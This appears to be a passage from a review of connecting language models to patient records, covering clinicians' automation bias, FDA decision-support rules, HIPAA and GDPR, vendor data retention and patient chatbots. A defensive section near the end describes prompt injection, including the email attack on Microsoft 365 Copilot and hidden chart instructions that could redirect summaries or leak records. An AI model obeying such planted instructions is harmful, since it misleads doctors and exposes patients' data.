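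*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment done before hospitals connected language models to patient records. Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each of 50 images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

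AI errors also misled physicians who had been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given recommendations without these errors. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

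That figure averages over all six cases, but only three had bad advice. If the sound advice helped both groups equally, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

#### When a citation seems to support the mistake

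Hospitals hope citations will help doctors catch errors, since doctors can check the evidence themselves. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could revise their own. The sources were guidelines, textbooks and case reports, not patients' charts.

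Overall the tool helped. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. Their reactions depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source supported the tool's answer:

| What the physician did | A source seemed to support the tool | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Was wrong at first, then adopted the tool's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
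| Was right at first, then resisted the tool's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues almost always resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it. When a source did seem to support the wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random. Physicians whom the tool had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously, so the citations did not necessarily change their minds. The study also required every physician to judge the sources, a step a busy doctor might skip.

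A chart can supply many citations that support an answer but still mislead. For example, a link to the feverish patient's three-week-old creatinine result supports the number in the answer, and a doctor who checks only the value, not the date, will feel reassured.

Giving clinicians explanations of AI output has not solved the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

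#### Errors that nobody planted

The advice in these experiments is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In the Pakistani trial, it was wrong in half of the cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that came closer to ordinary work, because the AI made its own mistakes. The trial covers 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in only 2.3% of them, or about 120, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

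The 77.5% match rate overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 cases the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right answer to a wrong one. Over the whole trial, the AI helped the pathologists much more often than it hurt them. They went from wrong to right 477 times with AI and lost accuracy 32 times.

The 81 cases still count against human review, because people and software tended to fail on the same difficult slides. If their mistakes were unrelated, a reviewer would catch most of the software's errors. Instead, review was least reliable on the slides where the software was most likely to be wrong. Something similar could happen with charts, since a note ambiguous enough to mislead a model might also mislead a tired doctor.

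#### Evidence from routine care

Studies of everyday work are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, tested whether specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. Software did little better than guessing at identifying which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

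*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all of those they did use. They were clearly not accepting drafts blindly, but neither finding measures how many errors they caught. A doctor may edit a draft because it is too long or too cheerful and still miss a wrong dose.

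None of these experiments planted mistakes in answers drawn from a patient's own record. Clinicians may be better at catching those mistakes when they involve simple facts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify. A clinician can check a creatinine result against the chart with one click, but a diagnosis may take an hour of thought to check. By the same logic, clinicians would be worst at catching errors in long summaries and in advice that combines facts from many notes.

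Current models make fewer mistakes than the old ones used in the planted-error experiments. Clinicians therefore have fewer errors to catch, but they are not better at catching them. Each remaining error may be harder to spot because errors are rarer and probably more plausible.

### The FDA's test

US regulators also rely on the clinician's check. If software that supports clinical decisions meets four criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it is not legally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration does not oversee it as one. The agency explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29.

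The first criterion excludes software that analyzes medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. A model that analyzes a chest X-ray therefore remains a device, while one that uses the radiologist's written report may not be. The software must also work with medical information, such as test results, and support a health professional's judgment without replacing it. The fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

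FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. For the feverish woman, the software would show the creatinine with its date, the dosing rule behind the cefepime recommendation, and a warning if today's result had not arrived. FDA also expects the inputs to include all material information, which is hard to guarantee when a fault like Saint-Luc's can keep pathology results from reaching the model.

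Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. FDA cites automation bias as a reason, and defines it to include both following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt, which is how omissions cause harm.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. An article in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings.

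The uncertainty matters for a chat window that accepts any question. FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify. It also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if the software meets the other criteria. The question about the feverish patient is similar. But if her blood pressure is falling and she needs a drug within minutes, the same question seems to involve a time-critical decision. The developer can state that the tool is not for emergencies, but a doctor in a hurry may use it anyway.

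The fourth criterion also concerns only what the software enables, so a tool with a clear link behind every claim could satisfy it even if nobody opened the links. The heart failure study suggests that physicians will often stop at the summary. FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test usability. A hospital could go further by putting a few known errors into practice charts, such as an outdated creatinine or a missing blood thinner, and counting how many clinicians notice them before choosing a dose.

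## Privacy and security when a model can read records

One question to a language model about a patient can leave copies of the patient's data with several organizations, each with its own rules on who may read them and when to delete them. A clinician can catch a wrong dose by checking the answer against the chart, but that check won't show her where the data went.

### The copies one question leaves behind

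Suppose the feverish patient's doctor asks, through ChatGPT's connection to Epic, whether the creatinine is rising. ChatGPT requests the results using the doctor's Epic permissions. OpenAI's computers process the results with her question, and the answer goes into her conversation history. Both the hospital and OpenAI may log the exchange. If she then uses another company's tool in the same conversation, patient data may go to that company too.

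How long OpenAI keeps its copies depends on the product. OpenAI's *Your data* covers the API, which hospitals and software companies use to build tools on OpenAI's models. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can contain the question and the answer. Hospitals that send patient data through the API normally have to use a setting that keeps this content out of the logs.

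OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) covers ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, where OpenAI keeps conversations until the contract ends unless a user deletes them or the customer chooses a shorter period. ChatGPT for Healthcare has a separate guide, so the same period may not apply. The app may also store some data, such as unfinished edits to a message, on the doctor's device.

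| Where the data are | Who can see them | How long they stay | What governs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital record | Staff whose role allows it | Years, under state law and hospital policy | Health privacy law |
| Connector | Software using the doctor's sign-in | At Saint-Luc, only while the session runs | Chart permissions and hospital settings |
| Model provider's computers | The provider's systems | On OpenAI's API, up to 24 hours in a cache | Contract with the provider |
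| Conversation history | The doctor, colleagues she shares it with, authorized administrators | In ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise, up to the whole contract | Contract and hospital policy |
| Provider's abuse logs | The provider's systems and sometimes its reviewers | On OpenAI's API, up to 30 days by default | Contract and retention setting |
| Hospital's audit logs | Privacy and security staff | As long as the hospital decides | Health privacy law and hospital policy |
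| Another company's tool | That company | As long as its own policy allows | A separate contract, if there is one |
| The doctor's device | Anyone who can unlock it | Until the app or the user clears it | Hospital device policy |

OpenAI's strictest API setting, Zero Data Retention, still leaves some copies of data. Uploaded files and some stored conversations remain until someone deletes them. OpenAI may also cache an encrypted form of the processed text for up to 24 hours. Under every setting, it scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected matches for manual review. The scan could conceivably flag a clinical photograph of a child by mistake.

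### What US law allows

The main US health privacy law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It covers protected health information, which is health data that identifies a patient. A hospital may use this information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient each time, so HIPAA doesn't generally require it to get a patient's consent before a model reads her chart to help treat her.

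#### The contract with the AI company

A company that handles protected health information for a hospital must first sign a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what the company may do with the data. A 2024 version of OpenAI's agreement, which newer contracts may have replaced, requires OpenAI to safeguard the data, report breaches promptly and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. The hospital is responsible for matching each answer to the right patient.

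The same document caps OpenAI's liability at $1 million or three times the customer's annual payments, whichever is greater. For a hospital that pays $2 million a year, the cap is $6 million, or $12 per patient if a breach exposed the records of 500,000 patients.

The agreement covers only some of the software's features. According to OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, it applies to ordinary chat and web searches that use OpenAI's own index. It does not apply to a newer memory feature that draws on past chats, or to tasks that start automatically when something happens in a connected app. Those features are off by default, but an administrator can turn them on for work that involves no patient data. OpenAI's March guide for ordinary Enterprise workspaces bars patient data from all web searches, so staff who move between products could easily confuse the rules.

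Even a feature covered by the agreement can expose a patient. OpenAI's list of covered features includes publishing sites to the public internet, so a clinician could post a patient's chart summary by mistake, and the agreement would do little to help that patient. The connection to Epic also needs checking, because OpenAI warns that enabling a plugin does not automatically bring every use of it under the agreement.

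#### The minimum necessary

HIPAA generally limits the use and sharing of patient data to the minimum necessary for the purpose. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists the exceptions, which include requests by care providers, and disclosures to them, for treatment. The feverish patient's hospital can therefore ask another hospital for all of her old notes.

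HHS explains in an official FAQ that a hospital's internal uses of patient data are not exempt from HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, even for treatment. The hospital can still adopt a policy that gives doctors and nurses the entire chart of any patient they treat, without a review of each use, but the policy must explain why they need the whole record. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the rules, includes a ban on using an entire medical record without a specific justification.

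A tool like Stanford's ChatEHR, which can load years of notes, fits such a policy when the user is treating the patient. Giving a model the whole chart is harder to justify for automated billing reviews, which Stanford also runs, because billing is not treatment.

Read literally, the exemption for disclosures to care providers does not cover AI companies, so the minimum necessary limit applies when a hospital sends one a chart. The limit also binds business associates directly, according to the text reprinted by Bricker Graydon. But in OpenAI's 2024 agreement, both sides accept that whatever the hospital sends is the minimum necessary, so in practice the hospital has to decide whether, for example, ten years of notes are too much for a question about creatinine.

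#### Changes in 2026

HHS published a revised HIPAA Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Organizations must comply by July 19, 2027, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*.

Much of the new HIPAA privacy rule concerns patients' access to their own records. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) also lists provisions on sharing data with social services. The 2021 proposal behind the rule would have exempted some care coordination from the minimum necessary limit. Hospitals that want to connect a model to records for care coordination should check the final wording before writing their policies.

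Stronger security requirements will take longer. At the end of 2024, HHS proposed an overhaul of the separate HIPAA Security Rule that would make encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) mandatory with few exceptions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved its target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it as a long-term action. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. For now, hospitals are connecting models under security rules that HHS last substantially updated more than ten years ago.

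#### Substance use treatment

Records from many addiction treatment programs have extra protection under a federal regulation called Part 2, which is meant to keep people from avoiding treatment for fear of prosecution or discrimination. In a fact sheet updated in January 2026, HHS explains that a patient can now give a single consent for all future uses in treatment, payment and health care operations. A hospital that receives records under that consent may generally pass them on under the ordinary HIPAA rules.

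Nobody may use the records in legal proceedings against the patient without her specific consent or a court order. A counselor's separate notes analyzing what a patient said in a session require their own consent. Organizations had to comply with the revised rules by February 16, 2026, the day HHS began civil enforcement, according to Foley Hoag's *42 C.F.R. Part 2 Civil Enforcement is Here*.

Under the revised rules, hospitals don't have to store these records separately. A model that loads the whole chart may therefore mix a clinic's addiction notes with everything else and mention them in a summary. The summary might include only "history of opioid use disorder", with no sign that this came from a protected record. A clerk who later received a legal request for the chart could release it without realizing that the restriction applied. This example is hypothetical. Such a mistake would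 be less likely if protected data had a label that also appeared in the model's answer.

### What European law requires

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. One exception allows it for diagnosis and care, under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy. A hospital can therefore use a model in a patient's care without relying on the patient's consent, much as in the United States.

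The GDPR limits how much data can be used more strictly than HIPAA does. Its principle of data minimization applies even to treatment and has no general exemption for exchanges between care providers. A hospital that uses an outside AI company needs a contract with that company and a legal basis for any transfer of data outside the EU. If a breach puts patients at risk, the hospital must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. HIPAA allows up to 60 days for notifying patients.

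High-risk uses of personal data also require a written impact assessment in advance. Griot and colleagues completed one with Saint-Luc's data protection officer before launching their assistant at the hospital. They also notified the Belgian medicines agency that the hospital had built its own medical device. Neither step depended on whether the model ran inside or outside the hospital.

OpenAI lets eligible API customers choose the region where it stores their data. In Europe, it can also process the data. In the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, it offers only storage, so the model may process a British patient's chart in another country. Regional service costs 10% more for models released since March 5, 2026.

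### Exposures that have already happened

The best-documented risks come from sending data to another company and relying on its security, and have little to do with how a language model works.

#### A breach at a vendor

In February 2024, intruders used a stolen password to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, a US company that processes insurance claims. The sign-in page they used did not require a second proof of identity. The breach affected about 190 million people. An AI vendor would be in Change Healthcare's position if thousands of hospitals sent it their records.

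A hospital can limit the damage from a breach by sending the vendor less data and having it deleted quickly. If the vendor kept nothing after each answer, an intruder could steal only the data passing through the system at the time. OpenAI (2026) lets hospitals control their own encryption keys, which protects stored conversations. But a model has to process readable text, so an intruder who controlled the running system could read it too.

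#### Data that a vendor keeps longer than expected

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The order did not apply to Enterprise customers or to those with Zero Data Retention, so hospitals with those contracts were unaffected. But a doctor who had pasted a patient's history into a personal account could not have it deleted. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

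OpenAI can also remove a model from the zero-retention program to investigate or prevent severe misuse, after notifying the customer in writing. It may then keep conversations that its software flags as likely policy violations and have people review them. The software might flag questions about overdoses or dangerous infections, which are routine in a hospital.

OpenAI promises not to train its models on business customers' data. Since March 2023, it has not trained them on API data unless the customer opts in. A company can keep this promise and still store a readable copy of a patient's chart for weeks.

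#### Another user's conversations

In March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the fault. A title such as "Cefepime for Mrs. Alvarez" would have revealed her name and that she probably had an infection. A hospital's access controls can't protect against a fault like this, because the data have already left the hospital.

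### Attacks that researchers have demonstrated

Other risks depend more on the model itself. Researchers have shown that attacks on the model can work, but success in a test doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed in a hospital.

#### Models that repeat their training data

A model that reads a chart to answer a question does not normally learn from it, because the chart is part of the input and the model's internal settings stay the same. Training changes those settings, and a model can memorize some of its training text and reproduce it. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that had appeared in only one document.

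Medical records have proved harder to extract in some tests. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues trained versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on hospital notes with invented patient names added. Simple attacks could not meaningfully link the names to the patients' illnesses. The researchers warned that better attacks might succeed, and newer models can memorize far more.

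A 2025 study from MIT, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, introduced tests to distinguish memorized facts from reasonable guesses in models trained on structured health records. A model that predicts a patient with diabetes takes metformin reveals little about her, because many people with diabetes take it, but a model that produces her unusual diagnosis may have memorized her record. The model in the study leaked more when the tester already knew more about the patient. An attacker who needs a dozen of her test results to learn one more fact is less of a threat than one who needs only her age, although a former partner or employer may already know a lot about her.

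Hospitals that use a vendor under a no-training agreement largely avoid this risk. Those that train their own models on patient records face it even if the data never leave the building. The small model that learned to search FHIR records, for example, was trained on the charts of 100 patients. A hospital that trains a model this way could restrict it to staff who may see the original records. It could also test the model for memorization before sharing it with anyone else, though a model that passes might still reveal records under attacks the test didn't include.

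#### Putting names back on anonymous records

Hospitals often remove names from records before using them for research or testing. In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, identified the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names by matching his birth date, sex and ZIP code with a public list of voters. She later estimated that those three facts were enough to identify 87% of Americans, though another researcher later put the figure at 63%.

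HIPAA now has a standard de-identification method that would have prevented this attack. It requires hospitals to remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including full birth dates and most ZIP codes. The remaining data are no longer protected health information, so the hospital can share them without a business associate agreement. Under the GDPR, data remain personal if someone could reasonably link them back to the patient.

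Free text is the hardest part of a patient record to anonymize. A note might describe a patient as the only survivor of a bus crash that was in the news. Software that removes names and dates could leave that sentence in, and a language model with web access could find the news report in seconds. Doctors' questions to the model can contain the same kind of detail, so hospitals should treat even anonymized conversation logs as sensitive. Keeping less text protects patients more reliably than trying to remove every identifying detail from it.

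#### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. If a document contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may follow it instead of treating it as information. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In 2025, the company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said the attack had affected no customers.

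Many people can add text to a patient's chart. Patients send messages, other hospitals send letters, and clerks scan forms from strangers. A hidden instruction in one of these documents might make a model leave something out of a summary. If the model could also browse the web or send email, the instruction might make it send the chart to someone outside the hospital.

Read-only access to Epic prevents a command in a document from changing the chart or placing an order, but the command could still cause the model to mislead the doctor or pass data to another tool. A hospital can reduce the risk of a data leak by turning off tools that can send data elsewhere whenever a conversation contains patient records. OpenAI's healthcare workspaces leave several kinds of outside network access off by default. Developers also train models to ignore commands in documents. This helps, but no known method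 makes a model ignore all of them, so a hospital should assume that the model will follow some.

### Risks in how the connection works

A connected model can also expose data when it works as designed and nobody attacks it. It might open more of a patient's chart than necessary, or open the wrong patient's chart. Both problems occurred in hospitals long before AI, but little is known about how often connected models cause them.

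#### Opening more than the question needs

Most connected tools inherit the permissions of the person using them, which Griot and colleagues describe as strict data minimization. However, an assistant with a doctor's permissions may read more of the record than the doctor would. A doctor who wants a creatinine result usually opens just the laboratory page, but the assistant may also read every psychiatric note.

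ChatGPT's Epic connection covers every chart the doctor is allowed to open, which in a large hospital could be thousands. An employee who wants to look up a neighbor or a celebrity could do so faster with a tool that summarizes a patient's whole history.

Audit logs, which record who opened what, are the usual defense against curious staff. They work only if someone reviews them, and agents could make that harder. An old psychiatric note stands out in the log when a surgical nurse opens it alone, but it would be easy to miss if an agent opened 200 documents for every question. Logging the question as well would make the entries easier to interpret, but it would also create another store of sensitive text.

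Narrow requests limit what the model reads in the first place. A tool could fetch only laboratory results for a question about creatinine, then ask before opening psychiatric or addiction notes. This increases the risk of omitting relevant information.

#### Answering about the wrong patient

If a doctor gives ChatGPT a name that two patients share and it opens the wrong chart, she learns private facts about a stranger and might treat her own patient based on them. The same mix-up could happen in a long conversation if the doctor moves on to a new patient but the previous one's results are still in the text the model receives.

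Saint-Luc ties each conversation to one patient. A hospital that uses ChatGPT could tell staff to identify patients by record number instead of name and to start a new conversation for each patient. Neither measure helps if someone has filed a letter in the wrong chart, because the model would find another person's data in the correct patient's record.

### Vendor-hosted and on-site models

Running a model inside the hospital removes the vendor's copies of the data and most of the risk from a breach or court order at the vendor. The hospital must still protect its own copies. Griot and colleagues state that their assistant stores no data permanently outside the running session. But its screen lists earlier conversations, and the team later sorted thousands of them by opening message and title, so some text must remain in the hospital, where an intruder might find it.

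On-site tools may also use outside services. For example, Saint-Luc's assistant reaches internal guidelines stored in Microsoft's cloud through a secured gateway limited to documents without patient data. Hidden instructions, mistaken identity and excessive access are just as possible with an on-site model as with a vendor's.

#### Cost

An on-site model is expensive for a hospital whose staff ask it few questions. Saint-Luc's staff sent 20,225 messages between May and October 2025, a rate of about 46,000 a year. At $0.16 each, the average cost of a ChatEHR query at Stanford, a year's messages would cost about $7,400. Saint-Luc's $400,000 server would therefore take more than 50 years to pay for itself, and even a $50,000 machine would take almost seven. This comparison leaves out electricity and staff for the server, and subscription fees for the pay-per-query option. The server also does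 other work, and the hospital's use of the assistant was still growing. Even so, privacy and control are better reasons than savings for a hospital like this to buy its own hardware.

Hosting a model also makes the hospital responsible for work that a vendor would otherwise do, but it lets the hospital decide when the model changes. Saint-Luc tests each new model on medical exam questions and its own tasks, then has selected physicians try it before everyone else.

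#### Quality

A hospital that chooses a model it can download may lose some accuracy, depending on the task. The loss may be small for looking up single facts, since downloadable models did well on the Finnish cancer records and one beat Gemini 3 Flash on the FHIR search test. The gap was much wider on PhysicianBench's specialist chart reviews, where the best downloadable model finished fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5. Both kinds of model have improved since these tests.

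Some hospitals could use much cheaper hardware for simple questions. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Yurt, Karl and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition on answering patients' questions from excerpts of hospital notes. The team ran everything on Apple computers and scored above average on two of the four tasks. Most of the work ran on a laptop with 48 GB of memory, though the largest model needed a desktop with 96 GB. The excerpts in the newest test set averaged about 500 words, so the results don't show that a laptop could handle a chart of several million words.

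#### Keeping the record away from the model

A hospital can also use a vendor's model without sending it the chart. Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024), in *DOSSIER*, built a system that checks claims about a patient, such as whether she received a blood thinner in the past 12 hours. As in FHIRPath-QA, the model only writes a query, and the hospital's computer runs it. The model receives only the claim and the column headings of the hospital's tables. A separate medical knowledge database, also kept by the hospital, supplies facts such as that warfarin is a blood thinner.

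With Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, DOSSIER judged 75.1% of claims correctly. MedAlpaca, a small medical model that ran locally and read the patient's data directly, judged 37.3% correctly. DOSSIER did better partly because Claude 2 was a much stronger model, and a hospital today could run a far better local model than MedAlpaca.

DOSSIER's design protects the record better than any retention policy, because the vendor never receives the record and so cannot leak it. But the doctor's claim still goes to the vendor, and it may contain the patient's name or diagnosis. Like FHIRPath queries, DOSSIER works only on structured data, so a hospital would need another tool to read the notes.

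## Patients who connect their own records to a chatbot

Suppose the feverish 78-year-old woman recovers and goes home. A week later, a new creatinine result appears in her patient portal, the hospital's website for viewing her records, and she asks a chatbot whether the result is dangerous. If she has connected her record, the chatbot can compare the new result with those from her hospital stay. But no doctor reads the answer before she acts on it, and she might stop taking a drug or decide not to call anyone.

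She can also connect several providers at once. A chatbot could then detect that her cardiologist and the hospital have prescribed drugs that interact, or it could merge two conflicting medication lists. HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy of her record, but it usually doesn't cover the copy she sends to a chatbot company.

Many patients already share their data by hand. Sayres and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which about a third of US adults had asked a language model about their health in the past year. Of those, 41% had uploaded personal medical information.

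### ChatGPT and other consumer products

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT, for a limited group of users. On July 23, it began opening a redesigned version to US adults on free and personal paid plans, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A user finds her hospital in a list, signs in to its portal and agrees to share her records. The company b.well, which connects apps to US health care providers, then brings the records into ChatGPT. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* traces this arrangement to the 21st Century Cures Act, which gives patients the right to move their records into outside apps.

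ChatGPT then prompts the user to check her listed conditions and medications, which may be out of date. Her corrections change only her profile in ChatGPT. If she marks warfarin as stopped, the hospital's list will still include it until she tells the hospital.

OpenAI promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target ads. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) still allows a limited number of staff and contractors to see the data to improve model safety, unless the user has opted out.

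Since January, OpenAI has expanded where ChatGPT can use connected health records. In its original help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI promised that health information and memories would never flow back into a user's main chats. But early users held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside the separate health space, so the July version can use connected records in any conversation, with permission. At first, ChatGPT asked before each use by default. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, new connections since September follow the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. That seems to let ChatGPT read the records without asking each time. OpenAI announced these changes and kept chats from the old version under the old limits.

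Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic have rival products, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). Anthropic's Claude gets patients' records through HealthEx.

### Tools inside the hospital's portal

Hospitals can also offer a chatbot in their own portals, so patients don't have to send their records elsewhere themselves. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut introduced PatientGPT, built with the company K Health, in March 2026. Atlantic Health (2026) followed in New Jersey on August 11 with a test version that it planned to extend gradually. Patients open it in MyChart, Epic's patient portal, and it draws on their medications, chronic conditions and medical history.

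PatientGPT can book a video visit with one of Atlantic Health's doctors, sometimes within the hour. Pennic (2026) reports in *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* that the doctor receives the conversation, so the patient doesn't have to repeat her symptoms. This involves a clinician again, but only if the patient books. The hospital also earns money from visits, so it has a reason to tolerate a tool that recommends too many.

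Hartford HealthCare says its version runs on HIPAA-compliant infrastructure, with the same privacy and audit protections as the medical record. It also says, in a statement reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), that it does not use patient data to train "external AI models". The statement does not make clear whether Hartford or K Health trains its own models on the data. Atlantic Health's announcement does not mention storage or training.

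Little is public about how well PatientGPT answers questions. HealthLeaders reports that Hartford reviewed 200 interactions for quality and safety. Even if reviewers had found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about one in 70 interactions.

### Privacy law outside HIPAA

OpenAI says that HIPAA does not apply to its consumer health features, and it offers no business associate agreement for them. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told The Record that connecting a record removes its HIPAA protection, which she called dangerous. An article the center posted, *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), argues that OpenAI faces no federal limit like the one that stops a hospital from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser.

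HIPAA generally doesn't cover records that patients connect to a consumer chatbot themselves, but other federal laws give them some protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. OpenAI has promised not to sell users' personal data, so selling a user's diagnosis would break that promise. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach, including when the company itself shares data without permission. In 2023, the drug discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health data with advertisers and failing to notify those users.

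These federal rules mostly hold a company to what it has told its users, but some states go further. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that laws in Washington and Nevada may cover the data. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before collecting more health data than a requested service needs, and a separate signed authorization before selling any. Washington residents can also demand deletion and sue over violations. Only the state can enforce Nevada's law.

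The rules for medical devices differ too. The FDA exemption for decision support covers software for health professionals, so a chatbot for patients can't rely on it. OpenAI says Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which probably helps keep it outside the device rules.

### Answering patients from hospital notes

Patients ask about their records differently from doctors, often in long messages that mix worry, background and several questions. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) created a test called ArchEHR-QA from such messages. They took posts from a public health forum and paired each with a real, de-identified hospital note about a similar case. Where necessary, they changed small details in the post, such as "mother" to "father". In each of the 134 cases, the question and the note therefore come from different patients.

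For each case, annotators marked every sentence of the note excerpt as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Clinicians also wrote an answer of about 75 words. A model has to answer the question and cite the sentences it used. Its factuality score is an F1 score that compares the cited sentences with the essential ones. Its relevance score measures how closely its answer resembles the clinician's in wording and meaning.

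In the original tests of three open models, the best factuality score was 51.8% and the best relevance score was 33.8%. Neither score is the percentage of answers that were correct. A correct answer loses relevance points if its wording differs from the clinician's. People also disagreed about which sentences mattered, and the clinicians who first reviewed the labels changed 23% of them.

One person asked why surgeons had performed an emergency operation on their father's aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. According to the note, they operated because the aneurysm had ruptured. A model's answer included this, but added that the surgeons had operated to save his life after his heart stopped twice during the operation. His heart did stop twice, but only after surgery had begun, so the cardiac arrests can't explain the decision to operate.

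The scoring would hardly penalize this mistake. The answer cited both essential sentences and one supplementary sentence about the cardiac arrests, which gives it a factuality score of 0.8. It would get the maximum score of 1 on a second version that also rewards supplementary sentences. The clinician's reference answer contains a similar mistake, because it says the surgery was necessary since the patient's heart stopped twice during it.

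A 2026 competition expanded the dataset to 167 cases and split the work into four tasks. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Irankhah and Fodeh, 2026) describes an entry that combined several models, including GPT-5.2. On the test cases, it scored 61.9 out of 100 for finding the evidence and 80.4 for matching a clinician's answer to its evidence, but only 31.0 for writing an answer. The tasks and cases differ from those of 2025, so these scores don't show how much systems improved in a year.

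The Yale system still missed many necessary sentences. On the practice cases, it found 42% of them when it kept only the sentences that most of its models selected, and 64% when it kept any sentence that at least one model selected.

### Advice on when to seek care

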